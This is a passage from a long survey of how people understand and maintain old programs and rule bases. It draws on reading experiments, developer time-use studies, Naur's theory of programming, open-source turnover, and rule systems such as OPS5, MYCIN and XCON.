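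The order of the rules seems to matter as well. Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people interpreted rules faster and more accurately when each rule stood on its own than when the rules formed an if-then-else list. In the bank's list, the second rule applies only when the first does not, so a reader who looks only at the second rule would accept an applicant who had failed to repay a loan.

Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of added complexity make rules harder to use. They invented aliens and asked people to recommend meals or medicines for them, so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. A rule might state which foods suit an alien that is calm, or one that is nodding when the weather is sunny. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one they were given, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the recommendation. The researchers recorded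 how quickly and accurately participants answered, and how easy they found the rules to use.

The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often terms were repeated, and the number of newly defined concepts. For example, the instructions might define "restless" as "windy or grumpy" and then use "restless" in a later rule. A reader has to find the definition, check whether it fits the alien, and then return to the rule. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, and the pattern was similar across the three tasks and for both meals and medicines. In an earlier version of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), almost every kind of added complexity slowed people down, but extra lines and new concepts slowed them much more than repeated terms did.

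Hand-written rule bases often contain this kind of complexity, because their rules build on one another's conclusions. The definitions in the alien experiments were on the same page as the rules, but in a rule base a reader might first have to find several rules in different places that establish the same conclusion.

Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and others in which people sometimes predicted a program's results more quickly when it used intermediate concepts that they recognised. A doctor already knows what "gram-positive" means, so does not need to look it up, whereas "restless" had no established meaning when applied to the aliens. Rule writers may therefore be able to make extra concepts easier to use by choosing terms that their readers already know. This would help less if the programmer maintaining a medical rule base had no medical training.

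None of the three alien tasks involved changing a rule. Participants could score perfectly by finding the relevant rule and applying it, without learning anything about the others. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how people use a small set of rules, but offer little about how people maintain a large one.

### Small programs and inexperienced readers

The code in recent experiments is often even shorter than the personnel databases of the 1980s. In *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* (2026), 32 undergraduates worked out the output of six short programs while researchers tracked their eye movements. Experiments with programs this short can show whether one way of writing a loop is easier to follow than another, but not how people find their way around a million lines of code.

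Researchers also tend to choose code that readers can understand without knowing anything else about the program. Arvan and colleagues selected only methods that used standard Java types and did not depend on the rest of their projects. This made the comparison fair but excluded most of the dependencies that make large programs hard to change. A delocalised plan cannot cause trouble in a 20-line method that a reader sees all at once.

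About 90 per cent of the code comprehension studies from 2010 to 2019 used students, according to Arvan and colleagues, and the practice has continued. Students are cheaper and easier to recruit, but they read code differently from professionals. Novices tend to read it from top to bottom, while experts jump to the parts that matter for its purpose, and brain scans show activity in different regions in the two groups. The close match between students' times and experts' rankings suggests that students can help researchers tell which of two short methods is harder. It does not show that professionals would take the same time or make the same mistakes.

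The usual tasks also differ from maintenance work. In the studies that Arvan and colleagues counted up to March 2026, 30 asked people to determine a program's output, but only four asked them to extend the code and four to fix a bug. Maintainers seldom have to work out by hand what a method returns, because they can run it, but they often have to decide where a new feature belongs and what else it might affect.

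Experiments may make programs look either easier or harder to understand than they are at work. The short texts leave out distant dependencies, which makes them easier. But most participants are new to the code and have minutes or a few hours to understand it, usually without help. Maintainers of a legacy system may have worked on it for years, can run it, and can sometimes ask a colleague who remembers why a strange line is there.

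## Observing developers who maintain old systems

Researchers can also study developers at their normal jobs, where the programs are large and developers can ask colleagues for help. Some researchers install software that records clicks and keystrokes, and others rely on interviews and surveys. These studies are mainly evidence of how developers try to understand code and what gets in their way. They seldom test whether the developers are right about their systems.

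### How much time goes on understanding

The estimates that developers spend 58 or 70 per cent of their time understanding code come from such recordings. For the 70 per cent estimate, Minelli, Mocci and Lanza recorded 18 developers for about 200 hours (*I Know What You Did Last Summer*, 2015). Seven were professionals and the rest were graduate students, and all worked on their own projects in Pharo, a Smalltalk programming environment.

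A recorder cannot detect thinking, so the researchers inferred it from pauses. They counted pauses of between one second and five minutes as understanding, and longer ones as breaks. If a developer typed for 10 seconds, stopped for 20, typed for another 5, and then answered a text message for two minutes, they would count 140 of the 155 seconds, or 90 per cent, as understanding.

Pauses account for nearly 66 of the 70 percentage points. Minelli and colleagues acknowledge that some pauses may have been interruptions. They expected developers' reading outside Pharo, which they did not count as understanding, to offset this error, but they had not checked whether the two errors were about the same size. One developer supplied more than half of the sessions.

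The 58 per cent figure comes from a larger study, *Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018), which recorded 78 professional developers on seven projects at two Chinese outsourcing companies for a total of 3,148 hours over two weeks. The study used the same limits for pauses, but also recorded what developers did in web browsers and document editors.

| Share of recorded time | Minelli and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
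|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 69.9% | 57.6% |
| Navigation | 3.6% | 24.0% |
| Editing | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Everything else | 21.7% | 13.4% |
| Understanding and navigation together | 73.4% | 81.6% |

Navigation means searching and browsing to find something, and researchers disagree about whether it is part of understanding. If it is, the second study has the higher figure.

Xia and colleagues also defined comprehension broadly. Of the 58 percentage points, 27 came from web browsers, 20 from programming environments and 10 from document editors. The browser time included reading email and looking up general problems, such as how to connect to a database. The figure for time spent studying the program's own code would be nearer to 20 per cent.

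Developers' own estimates are different again. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, asked 104 developers at Microsoft how they had divided their time in the previous week, and no single activity took up most of it. The survey listed understanding separately from designing, writing, editing and testing. A developer who stops to think while writing a function would probably report that time as writing, whereas a recorder would log it as understanding.

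These shares depend on the reader as well as the code, so they do not measure the code's complexity alone. In the Chinese companies, developers with less than three years of professional experience spent 66 per cent of their time on comprehension, while those with more than five years spent 44 per cent. One senior developer said that after more than 20 mostly similar projects he could tell from the requirements what the code would look like, but he would still need a lot of time on an unfamiliar kind of project.

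If programs become harder to understand as they age, comprehension should take up a larger share of developers' time on older projects. Xia and colleagues found almost no correlation between project age and comprehension time (0.09), but they had only seven projects, and the oldest had started less than six years earlier. Developers spent more time on comprehension in the three projects that had released their product. The average for these projects, weighted by number of participants, was about 63 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the four still in development. However, two of the three were Java projects that each used more than 20 outside libraries, and comprehension time had a strong positive correlation with the number of libraries. The third used only four libraries, and its developers spent 56 per cent of their time on comprehension, the same as in a similar project still in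 development.

The recordings also don't reveal when a developer struggles because they don't know the client's business. Five of the ten developers interviewed said that this made programs hard to understand. Yet when the researchers replayed 200 long comprehension sessions to look for causes, they attributed none of them to it. They most often blamed missing comments (46 per cent of sessions), and also unclear or missing documents (40 per cent) and meaningless names (38 per cent). Someone watching a replay of a developer going over an uncommented function again and again cannot tell whether the developer would have understood it at once with a better idea of how the client transfers money between funds.

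### Knowledge that developers keep in their heads

LaToza and colleagues also interviewed 11 Microsoft developers and surveyed another 176. Fewer than one in five of those invited to the surveys replied. In the first survey, 66 per cent of respondents said that understanding the reasons behind a piece of code was a serious problem, and 56 per cent said the same of code that someone else had written. Only 17 per cent had serious trouble with code they had written a while ago.

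Developers usually began by reading the code and running it in a debugger. If that failed, they asked a colleague. One interviewee described tracing an error on a web page into code that he did not own. He visited a colleague who knew that code, then tried a change, which did not work. When he went back, the colleague told him that the problem involved a third developer's work. After lunch the three discussed how the feature should behave, and the third developer took over the bug.

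Developers who got an answer this way hardly ever wrote it down. Adding a comment to the code meant going through the whole procedure for submitting a change. Some developers also thought their new knowledge was not authoritative enough, or worried that a comment under their name would make them the expert on that code. The next person with the same question had to ask again. Almost every team had a "historian", often its lead, who had been with the code longest and answered most of these questions.

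Interviewees said that teams almost never kept design documents up to date, but survey respondents said that their teams kept 51 per cent of them up to date. LaToza and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Developers can ask colleagues about an old system only while people who know it are still there. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) reports interviews with ten people at a space research centre, six of whom said that the centre loses knowledge of past failures because developers often join and leave teams. It also quotes an engineer from a pilot study who said that senior engineers' knowledge "isn't captured anywhere because they're so short on time".

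### Naur's theory of programming

The people in these studies could have written more down if they had had the time and a reason to. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the most important part of such knowledge could not be written down. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary.

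He took this meaning of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can do the following:

- They can explain which part of the real world each part of the program deals with, and how the program handles any relevant part of the world.
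- They can explain why each part of the program is the way it is.
- They can find a good way to fit a new demand into the existing program.

In the payroll example, the original programmers would know that the overtime module ignores employees' grades because everyone was entitled to overtime when they wrote it. They would also know whether the program already had a mechanism, perhaps for holiday pay, that could handle a cap for certain grades. To find such a mechanism, a programmer has to notice that the new demand resembles an old one. Naur thought no set of rules could capture such resemblances, just as none can capture the resemblance between two faces.

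In his main example, group A had written a good compiler, and group B had to produce one for a slightly extended version of the same language on a different computer. Group B received the full program text, design notes and personal advice from group A. Yet group A found that several of group B's important proposals for adding the extensions made no use of facilities already built into the compiler, even though the documentation discussed these at length. Group B instead wanted to add patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Members of group A saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

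Other programmers then took over group B's compiler without any help from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible but that a mass of additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and the death shows only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. New programmers can acquire the theory by working closely with people who have it. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and advised the owners of a dead program to discard the program text and let a new team solve the problem from scratch.

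Naur attributes decay to changes by people who lack the theory of the program, whereas Lehman attributes it to too little upkeep. If Naur is right, a stable team that knows its program well should be able to change it for years without much decay, and newcomers could damage it quickly even if they set aside plenty of time for upkeep.

The compiler case is an anecdote, and its original designers were the ones who judged group B's proposals. Group B had also spent much less time with the compiler and might have found the built-in facilities on its own after another year. Still, the case suggests that people can have the relevant information without being able to use it.

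Naur's argument for impossibility is weaker. Even if no set of rules can capture the resemblances that a programmer needs to notice, a reader might learn to notice them from examples. Naur uses Newton's mechanics to illustrate what it means to have a theory, and people have learned a good deal of mechanics from textbooks. The blogger codepoetics makes a related objection in *Holding A Theory*, that the program text transmits part of the theory. Letovsky and Soloway's advice to document why a variable exists also assumes that programmers can write part of the theory down.

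It is therefore reasonable to accept Naur's claim that code and documents are usually not enough, but not the stronger claim that they can never be enough. Researchers could test the stronger claim by asking several new teams to make the same changes to a program. All the teams would have the documents, but only some could consult the original developers. Judges who did not know which teams had this access could then compare the results.

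### When the main developers leave

Open-source projects provide a rougher test, because their main developers often leave and researchers can see from the records what happened next. The truck factor is the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated it by finding the smallest group of developers who were the main contributors to at least half the files. In 57 per cent of the 1,932 popular projects they studied, this group was one person.

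They counted a project as having survived if a newcomer became one of its main authors after the whole group had left. In one project, composer/satis, both main developers had stopped contributing by December 2015, and a third person had taken their place by January 2017. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on a much larger sample that included many less popular projects.

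| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all their main developers at least once | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
| Survived, as a share of those | 128 (41%) | 8,849 (27%) |

The studies' different definitions may explain part of the large difference in losses. Avelino and colleagues counted developers as having left only if someone else was still contributing at least a year later. This excludes projects in which all work stopped at once, which Nourry and colleagues appear to have included.

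New people can evidently take over a program after its main authors have gone, although this did not happen in most projects in either sample. But a takeover does not show that the newcomer recovered the original theory. Both research teams identified main authors by who had created and changed the files, so a newcomer who threw out half the code and rewrote it would count as having saved the project, even though this is close to what Naur recommended for a dead program. Newcomers may also have talked to the old developers. Where nobody took over, perhaps nobody needed the program any more.

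Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 of the developers who had taken over projects. The developers reported that their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the official code. Understanding the code was not a main obstacle, which suggests that it is feasible to understand an abandoned program. However, the survey would have missed anyone who had tried to understand the code and given up.

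Losing developers seems to do some harm even when a project continues. *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022) cites research that found more defects in projects with more orphaned code (code whose authors have left). Nourry and colleagues cite a study of 174 open-source projects, which found that projects with higher turnover tended to fix bugs more slowly. These are correlations, and developers may also be more likely to leave a project already in trouble.

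Teams can reduce the risk by having developers review one another's changes. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) examined five large projects that do this, including Rust and Kubernetes. If only a file's authors know it, turnover puts about 80 per cent of the files at risk on average. Assuming that reviewers also understand the files they review, the share is between 22 and 45 per cent, depending on the project. A reviewer who has discussed a change with its author probably knows some of the reasons for it, but may know little about the rest of the system.

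### Legacy systems and language models

In the larger study, 70 per cent of the open-source projects that lost their main developers first did so within three years of starting. Owners of legacy systems may have to replace knowledge that went missing decades ago. Two of the developers interviewed by Xia and colleagues had led rebuilds of legacy systems, and they said that such systems always have little or no documentation. Their teams had to reconstruct it from the code, and spent more than 90 per cent of their time on comprehension. This is only two people's estimate, but it is far above the average of 58 per cent in the recordings.

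An owner can have good reason to keep a system that nobody fully understands, although Naur would have advised starting again. The team building a replacement needs somebody who can say what it should do, and after 40 years the old code may be the only complete record of the rules an organisation follows. This may be partly why US agencies have been slow to modernise the systems that GAO singled out.

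Language models might make lost knowledge easier to recover, because they can read far more code and correspondence than a new team can. Zheng, Tu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Code-Survey* on eBPF, a part of the Linux kernel that lets users run small programs inside it. They had a model fill in a questionnaire about each of about 16,000 commits, with "I'm not sure" as a permitted answer. The model summarised the commit in one sentence, classified it as a bug fix, a new feature or something else, and estimated its complexity. In their method, human experts or other models check a sample of the answers, and eBPF experts gave the findings an initial confirmation.

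Nobody could realistically have read all of this material by hand, so the resulting database could be very useful to maintainers. But Zheng and colleagues evaluated the model's answers and did not test whether maintainers who used them could better predict the effects of a change.

The difference would matter even if the model never made a mistake. Suppose a model translates an old COBOL payroll program into Java, and for a year the new program pays every employee exactly what the old one would have. One rule in the program exempts people hired before 1987 from a pension deduction, because of an agreement with a union that no longer exists. If the maintainers do not know this, they cannot judge whether to keep the rule when pension law changes, and they are no better off than they were with the COBOL.

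They could ask the model, much as developers at Microsoft asked their team's historian. The model may well find the reason for the rule if it appears in an old email that the model has read, but if nobody wrote the reason down, the model can only infer one. The inference may be plausible and wrong, like the experienced programmer's explanation of IREC, and the colleague who could have corrected it may have left long ago. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics argues that language models are extremely good at following the traces of a theory in code but lack the theory itself, and so tend to extend programs in odd ways, as group B did. This is one programmer's opinion, and the criticism of how models extend programs may not apply to newer models.

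To find out what maintainers learn from a model's explanations of an old system, researchers could give the explanations to one group and have another work from the code alone. They could then take the model away and ask both groups what the system would do in new cases and what a given change would break. This would show whether the maintainers understood the system well enough to notice when the model was wrong. A test with the model still available would be more relevant to an owner who only wants to keep the system running.

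## How rules that are clear one by one interact

Maintainers of an old program often have to guess why a line is there and what depends on it. A rule base looks easier to take over because a newcomer can read any rule on its own, but the behaviour of the whole set depends on the order in which the inference engine uses the rules and on the facts each rule leaves for the others. The experiments on reading rules used sets that fit on a page, while a working rule base may contain thousands of rules.

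### One cycle in OPS5

OPS5 is a production-rule programming language developed at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Forgy's *OPS5 User's Manual* (1981), its inference engine repeats the usual cycle of matching the rules to the stored facts, choosing one matching rule by conflict resolution, and carrying out its actions. It stops when no rule matches.

A rule "fires" when the engine carries out the rule's actions, which can add, remove or modify facts. Each fact has a time tag, a number that is higher the more recently a rule or a user created or changed the fact.

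One of Forgy's sample rules finds a coloured block. If there is an active goal of finding a block of some colour, and a block of that colour exists, the rule records the block as the result and marks the goal as satisfied. Suppose the stored facts are a goal of finding a red block (time tag 1), a small red block (2) and a large red block (3). The rule matches once with each block. This gives two instantiations, which are combinations of a rule with matching facts, and the engine has to choose between them.

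OPS5 offers two strategies for this choice. LEX, the default, prefers instantiations that use the newest facts, and then those with the most specific conditions. MEA applies one further test before these, according to LispWorks, a company that sells a later rule language. Here LEX chooses the large block. The rule then marks the goal as satisfied, so the instantiation with the small block no longer matches and never fires. If somebody had entered the blocks in the opposite order, the program would have found the small one. A reader could not learn this from the rule alone, because its text does not mention the age of the facts.

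### Three discount rules

The choice matters more when several rules set the same value. Suppose that a shop has three rules:

- A: IF the customer is a student, THEN set the discount to 10 per cent.
- B: IF the order is above 500, THEN set the discount to 15 per cent.
- C: IF the customer is a student and the order is above 500, THEN set the discount to 20 per cent.

A student orders goods worth 600, so all three rules match. Assume that each rule fires once and that a later discount overwrites an earlier one.

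| Order of firing | Discount after each rule | Student pays |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10%, 15%, 20% | 480 |
| C, A, B | 20%, 10%, 15% | 510 |
| C, B, A | 20%, 15%, 10% | 540 |

Only the last rule to fire affects the price. The shop presumably wrote C to give these students 20 per cent, but a strategy like LEX would fire C first, and the other rules would then overwrite its discount. If a clerk enters the customer first and the order second, the order is the newer fact, so B and C fire before A, and C fires before B because it is more specific. A fires last, and the student gets 10 per cent. If the clerk enters the order first, B fires last, and the student gets 15 per cent.

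A programmer could repair this by adding to each rule the condition that no discount has been set. C would then fire first and give 20 per cent, and A and B would no longer match. But the new condition has nothing to do with the shop's policy, and it works only if C goes first. If the shop moved the same rules to an engine that tried them in the order A, B, C, the student would get 10 per cent.

Davis and King call this kind of dependency implicit context. A rule may be right only because the engine has already tried certain other rules, even though its conditions don't include that requirement. Davis and King cite Allen Newell's simulations of human memory, some of which differ only in the order of two rules yet behave very differently. Programmers also add special symbols, or tags, to the facts just to trigger one particular rule. Davis and King quote Moran, who built a psychological model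 with such tags and found it very delicate: "one little slip with a tag and it goes off the track".

### Knowing which rules interact

Anyone can check three rules by hand, but a rule base with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 750 rules make 280,875 pairs. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) reports that XCON, a system that configured computers, grew to 6,200 rules. That makes 19,216,900 pairs. At one minute a pair, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than two years to check the 750 rules and about 160 years to check XCON's.

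Few of these pairs interact. A rule about student discounts probably has no effect on a rule about address labels. But a maintainer who changes one rule cannot safely ignore the others without first checking that they are irrelevant. Checking pairs is also not enough, because two rules may cause trouble only when a third has taken effect.

*Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes this difficulty in an OPS5 system that translated astronomers' requests into the detailed parameters planners needed to schedule the telescope. The system went into operation in December 1985, and about eight months later a colleague with little experience of the project took it over from the main developer. Someone adding a rule for merging exposures could find plenty of similar rules to copy, but could not easily tell what else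 the new rule might affect.

Lindenmayer and her colleagues proposed drawing a network of the rules. One rule "feeds" another if its action produces a fact that could match one of the other's conditions. For example, one rule in the Hubble system creates a record that two exposures might be merged, and another removes such a record if the first exposure is only for locating the target. Neither rule mentions the other. With the network, a maintainer could look up every rule that a change might directly affect, instead of reading the whole set.

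They had not yet built the tool when they wrote the paper. Its links would show only what might happen with some set of facts, so a maintainer would still have to work out which effects occur in practice. The discount rules, as first written above, do not feed each other, because none of them has the discount as a condition. A tool for finding interactions would therefore also need to look for rules that set the same value.

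The researchers suggested measuring a rule base's coupling by dividing the number of links by *n*². This measure has the same weakness as the normalised coupling in some studies of release histories. It falls as the rule base grows, even if a maintainer has just as many direct effects to check after changing a rule.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students in a program called GUIDON, and found that they left out much of what a student needs. The rules had seemed well suited to teaching because they were in near-English and MYCIN could print them to explain its advice. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, analyses what was missing.

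One of his examples is a rule that gives some evidence for two particular bacteria if five conditions hold: the patient has meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence about the cause, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Logically, the conditions could come in any order. But MYCIN works backwards, and when it reaches a condition it cannot yet evaluate, it tries other rules or asks the doctor. The order of the conditions therefore determines the order of the investigation. Because of the order of the first three, MYCIN establishes that the patient has meningitis before it checks whether the cause is bacterial, a diagnostic strategy of going from the general to the specific. Because the age condition comes before the one about alcoholism, MYCIN does not ask the doctor whether a small child is an alcoholic.

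The people who wrote the rule chose this order deliberately but did not record why. The order of the rules themselves, however, often had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a given question by number, and the numbers reflected when each rule had been entered. A maintainer who wondered why MYCIN asked one question before another therefore could not tell from the rules whether the order was an expert's strategy or an accident.

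The rules also omitted the reasons behind them. One rule forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey explains that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor needs to know this to justify breaking the rule when an infection may kill the child and stained teeth are the lesser harm. Wallis and Shortliffe mention a rule for choosing a pair of antibiotics that similarly omits the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other against certain serious infections.

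Clancey says that MYCIN worked well despite these omissions, and he credits its simple, uniform rules with making it quick to build and test. Teaching also requires more explanation than giving advice does. But the omissions mattered for maintenance too. When Clancey and his colleagues reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules and their conditions were for. The owners of an old rule base might have no authors left to consult, and Naur considered a program in that situation dead.

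Clancey also found that the meanings of terms had drifted. In MYCIN, the "significance" of an organism came to cover both evidence of an infection and the fact that a culture was not contaminated. Rule writers could keep using the vague term and still get correct results, as long as it influenced the conclusion they had in mind. Later readers had more trouble because the same word could mean different things in different rules.

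### When a rule's strength depends on other evidence

Advocates of rule-based systems argued that these systems were modular because a programmer could add or delete one rule without editing the rest. Davis and King expected many systems to keep behaving reasonably even after someone removed several rules.

In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, written in the 1980s, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) reply that this argument conflates two kinds of modularity. Rules are syntactically modular if people can add or delete one without rewriting the others, and semantically modular if the others also remain valid after the change. Rules are syntactically modular by design, but they are often not semantically modular when their conclusions are uncertain.

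Each MYCIN rule has a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which represents how much the evidence should change one's belief in a hypothesis. The rule has only one such number, so the change has to be the same whatever else is known. Heckerman and Horvitz write this as

*CF*(*H*, *E*, *e*) = *CF*(*H*, *E*, ∅),

where *H* is the hypothesis, *E* the new evidence, *e* the evidence already known, and ∅ stands for no earlier evidence. They show that when several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis, this holds only if two equations are true:

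*p*(*E* | *H* and *e*) = *p*(*E* | *H*)

*p*(*E* | not *H* and *e*) = *p*(*E* | not *H*)

Once we know whether the hypothesis is true, the earlier evidence must give us no further information about the new evidence. This is a strong assumption, as their example with three urns illustrates. Urn 1 contains one white ball and one black, urn 2 contains only white balls, and urn 3 only black ones. Somebody picks an urn at random, then draws balls from it one at a time, putting each one back. How strongly does a black ball support the hypothesis that this is urn 1?

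No single certainty factor is right for the rule "IF the ball is black, THEN it is urn 1", because the correct value depends on what was drawn before. If the black ball comes first, the factor should be 0. The chance of drawing black is one half from urn 1, and also one half if the urn is either 2 or 3, since urn 2 never gives a black ball and urn 3 always does. If a white ball came first, the urn cannot be urn 3, and the black ball then rules out urn 2, so the factor should be 1.

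The problem arises when there are more than two possible urns. "Not urn 1" is then a mixture of urns 2 and 3, and the earlier evidence changes the mixture. Heckerman and Horvitz cite a proof that with three or more competing hypotheses, the two equations cannot both hold if more than one piece of evidence changes our beliefs. An organism in a blood sample could belong to many species, so the proof applies to much of what MYCIN did. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014) argues that another medical system, INTERNIST-1, relied on the same assumption.

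Another problem arises when one piece of evidence has two possible causes. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglary, but much less strongly after a radio report of an earthquake that could have set it off. A rule that infers a burglary from an alarm therefore depends on what is known about earthquakes, even if the rule's author never thought of them.

The argument about what the numbers can mean is convincing, but it does not show how often MYCIN gave bad advice as a result. MYCIN's developers had reached a similar conclusion from experience. They had assumed that an expert could always write a new rule without looking at the others, but they report in *Knowledge Engineering* that they had to qualify this. Some experts wanted to see similar rules first, mainly because they found it hard to choose a certainty factor without a comparison. Rule writers also sometimes needed to know how the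 engine would use a new rule.

Heckerman and Horvitz exempt rules that are certain, except where a new rule contradicts an old one. For example, if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, and no further rule can make this false. The exception applies to the discount rules, which contain no probabilities but interfere with each other because they assign different values to the same thing. The exemption covers rules that only add permanent truths to the store of facts, not rules that overwrite facts, as OPS5 rules can.

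Heckerman and Horvitz recommend influence diagrams for uncertain knowledge. An expert draws an arrow from each fact to the facts it influences and gives probabilities for every combination. If the householder with the alarm remembers that it is April Fools' Day, the expert adds an arrow from the date to the neighbour's phone call and revises only the probabilities for the call. This makes the interactions visible, but it takes more work because, as in a decision table, the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no influence unless the expert can simplify them.

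### Rule groups and explicit control

Dividing a rule base into groups is probably the simplest way to make it easier to follow. If 750 rules fall into 15 groups of 50, and each rule affects only others in its own group, the number of pairs that could interact drops from 280,875 to 18,375. The Hubble system had seven goals, and its developers kept the rules for each goal or subgoal in one file, which made faults easier to locate.

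Its groups could still affect each other, however. In one example from Lindenmayer and colleagues, a rule for merging exposures reclassifies a pair of exposures as unmerged, and a rule in another group, for merging alignments, then acts on the pair. A maintainer who read only the first rule's file would miss this effect. Grouping rules helps most when developers also control which facts can pass between groups.

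Grouping rules goes against an early principle of rule-based systems, that any rule should be able to fire next. Lenat and Harris (1977), in *Designing a Rule System That Searches for Scientific Discoveries*, argued that most large, successful systems had already broken such principles for good reasons. Their mathematics program chose a job from a list and used only the rules relevant to that job. This left less room for unexpected combinations of rules, which a maintainer would probably welcome, though a researcher might regret it.

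A programmer can also state explicitly how the engine should choose between rules. Yen and colleagues built CLASP, a system in which a rule calls for a named operation, such as displaying a car's status, and separate methods describe how to carry it out in different situations. Each operation has its own procedure for choosing a method. By default, CLASP discards any method that the programmer has marked as less preferable, then any that a more specific method overrides, and uses the most recently defined of those left.

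If the shop wrote its three discounts as methods of one operation, the student would get 20 per cent however the clerk entered the facts, because C is more specific than both A and B. This is an improvement, but if the shop later deletes C, the student's discount will depend on which of A and B somebody wrote last, because neither is more specific than the other. Explicit control settles the conflicts that its designers foresaw and needs a fallback for the rest. In LispWorks' language, programmers choose a strategy for each group of rules, and the fallback can be even less predictable because LispWorks does not specify which rule will fire if the chosen tests leave a tie.

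NEOMYCIN made the diagnostic strategy explicit by moving it out of the individual medical rules and into general ones, such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them", which comes after the rules for common causes. A maintainer can read the strategy there instead of inferring it from the order of conditions in dozens of medical rules. But the general rules are also ordered, and Clancey admits that part of NEOMYCIN's strategy was still implicit in that order.

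### Automatic checks and recorded reasons

Because rules have a regular form, a program can search them for mistakes. EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN for building other systems, compared each new or changed rule with existing rules about the same subject. It reported a contradiction if two rules had the same conditions but conflicting conclusions. It also reported a rule as redundant if another rule needed only some of the same conditions to reach the same conclusion.

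These checks catch errors that a rule writer could easily make, but as defined, they would find nothing wrong with the discount rules. No two of the rules have the same conditions, and although A's single condition is also one of C's, their conclusions differ. A broader check could flag any two rules that can match the same customer and set different discounts. It would also flag A and C, where the difference is deliberate, so somebody would have to decide which warnings mattered.

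MYCIN's developers built another checker, for the ONCOCIN system, that also looked for missing rules. In the shop, whether the customer is a student and whether the order is above 500 make four combinations, and no rule covers an order of 500 or less from a non-student. A program can find this gap, but only the shop knows whether such customers should get nothing. Twenty conditions would make more than a million combinations, so a checker has to break the rules into smaller sets. The ONCOCIN checker could do this fairly easily because each rule was labelled with the context in which it applied, and all the rules it considered reached their conclusions with certainty.

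The developers of MYCIN also kept a library of old cases. After changing the rules, they could rerun many of these cases overnight and get a list of those where the advice had changed. This can reveal an interaction nobody thought to look for, even one involving a long chain of rules. But if the shop's library contained no student with a large order, all its tests could pass while such students paid the wrong price.

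None of these checks can recover the purpose of a rule, so its author has to write it down. A note with rule C might explain that its discount replaces the other two instead of adding to them. The note would not make the engine fire the rules in the right order, but a maintainer could learn from it that 10 per cent was wrong, which neither the rules nor an automatic check could show.

Good reasons are hard to collect, though. Clancey found that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or did so slowly and tentatively. Explanations also have no natural stopping point, since one for the tetracycline rule could go on into the chemistry of bone. In the later *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) thinks a justification should record what was wrong with the previous version of a rule and how people had been using that version. He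 no longer regards it as objective proof that the rule is correct.

He also came to believe that no notation could stop the meaning of terms from broadening as people add to a rule base. A note that was accurate when written may therefore mislead a reader ten years later, unless somebody has kept revising it along with the rules.

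## Case records of rule bases maintained for years

The best-documented example of a long-maintained rule base is XCON, which worked out how to assemble Digital Equipment Corporation's computers. Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Its technical editors had to check that each order was complete and that the parts would work together, and then draw plans for the factory. Digital failed three times to automate this job before it succeeded with XCON, originally called R1.

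### The first 850 rules

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a prototype in about three months of work, from two of Digital's manuals and conversations with one of its engineers. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that the prototype had about 250 rules in April 1979 and could handle simple orders. He guessed that it needed twice as many. By September it had 750, because special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

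McDermott found the missing rules by showing experts the program's plans. They could say what was wrong with a plan, and when they did, they usually mentioned other things nobody had told him. In the autumn six experts checked the plans for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. People at Digital expected the program to get at least 90 per cent of orders right soon.

From May to December 1980, however, factory staff sent in problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The causes were spread fairly evenly over five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions of components, errors in the order data, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules therefore caused roughly two-fifths of the reports, or problems in about 16 per cent of orders. Fifty orders had been far too few to cover what customers might ask for.

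Meanwhile, McDermott and three colleagues had rewritten the rules in OPS5, a newer version of the language they had been using. The work took about four person-months:

| Step | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| Old version | 750 |
| Removed tests of whether a subtask was finished, which had proved unnecessary | −100 |
| Removed repeated look-ups of component data, which OPS5 made unnecessary | −50 |
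| Merged duplicates and special cases, and simplified strategies | −150 |
| Added new abilities | +25 |
| Replaced parts written in another language, Lisp | +25 |
| New version | 500 |

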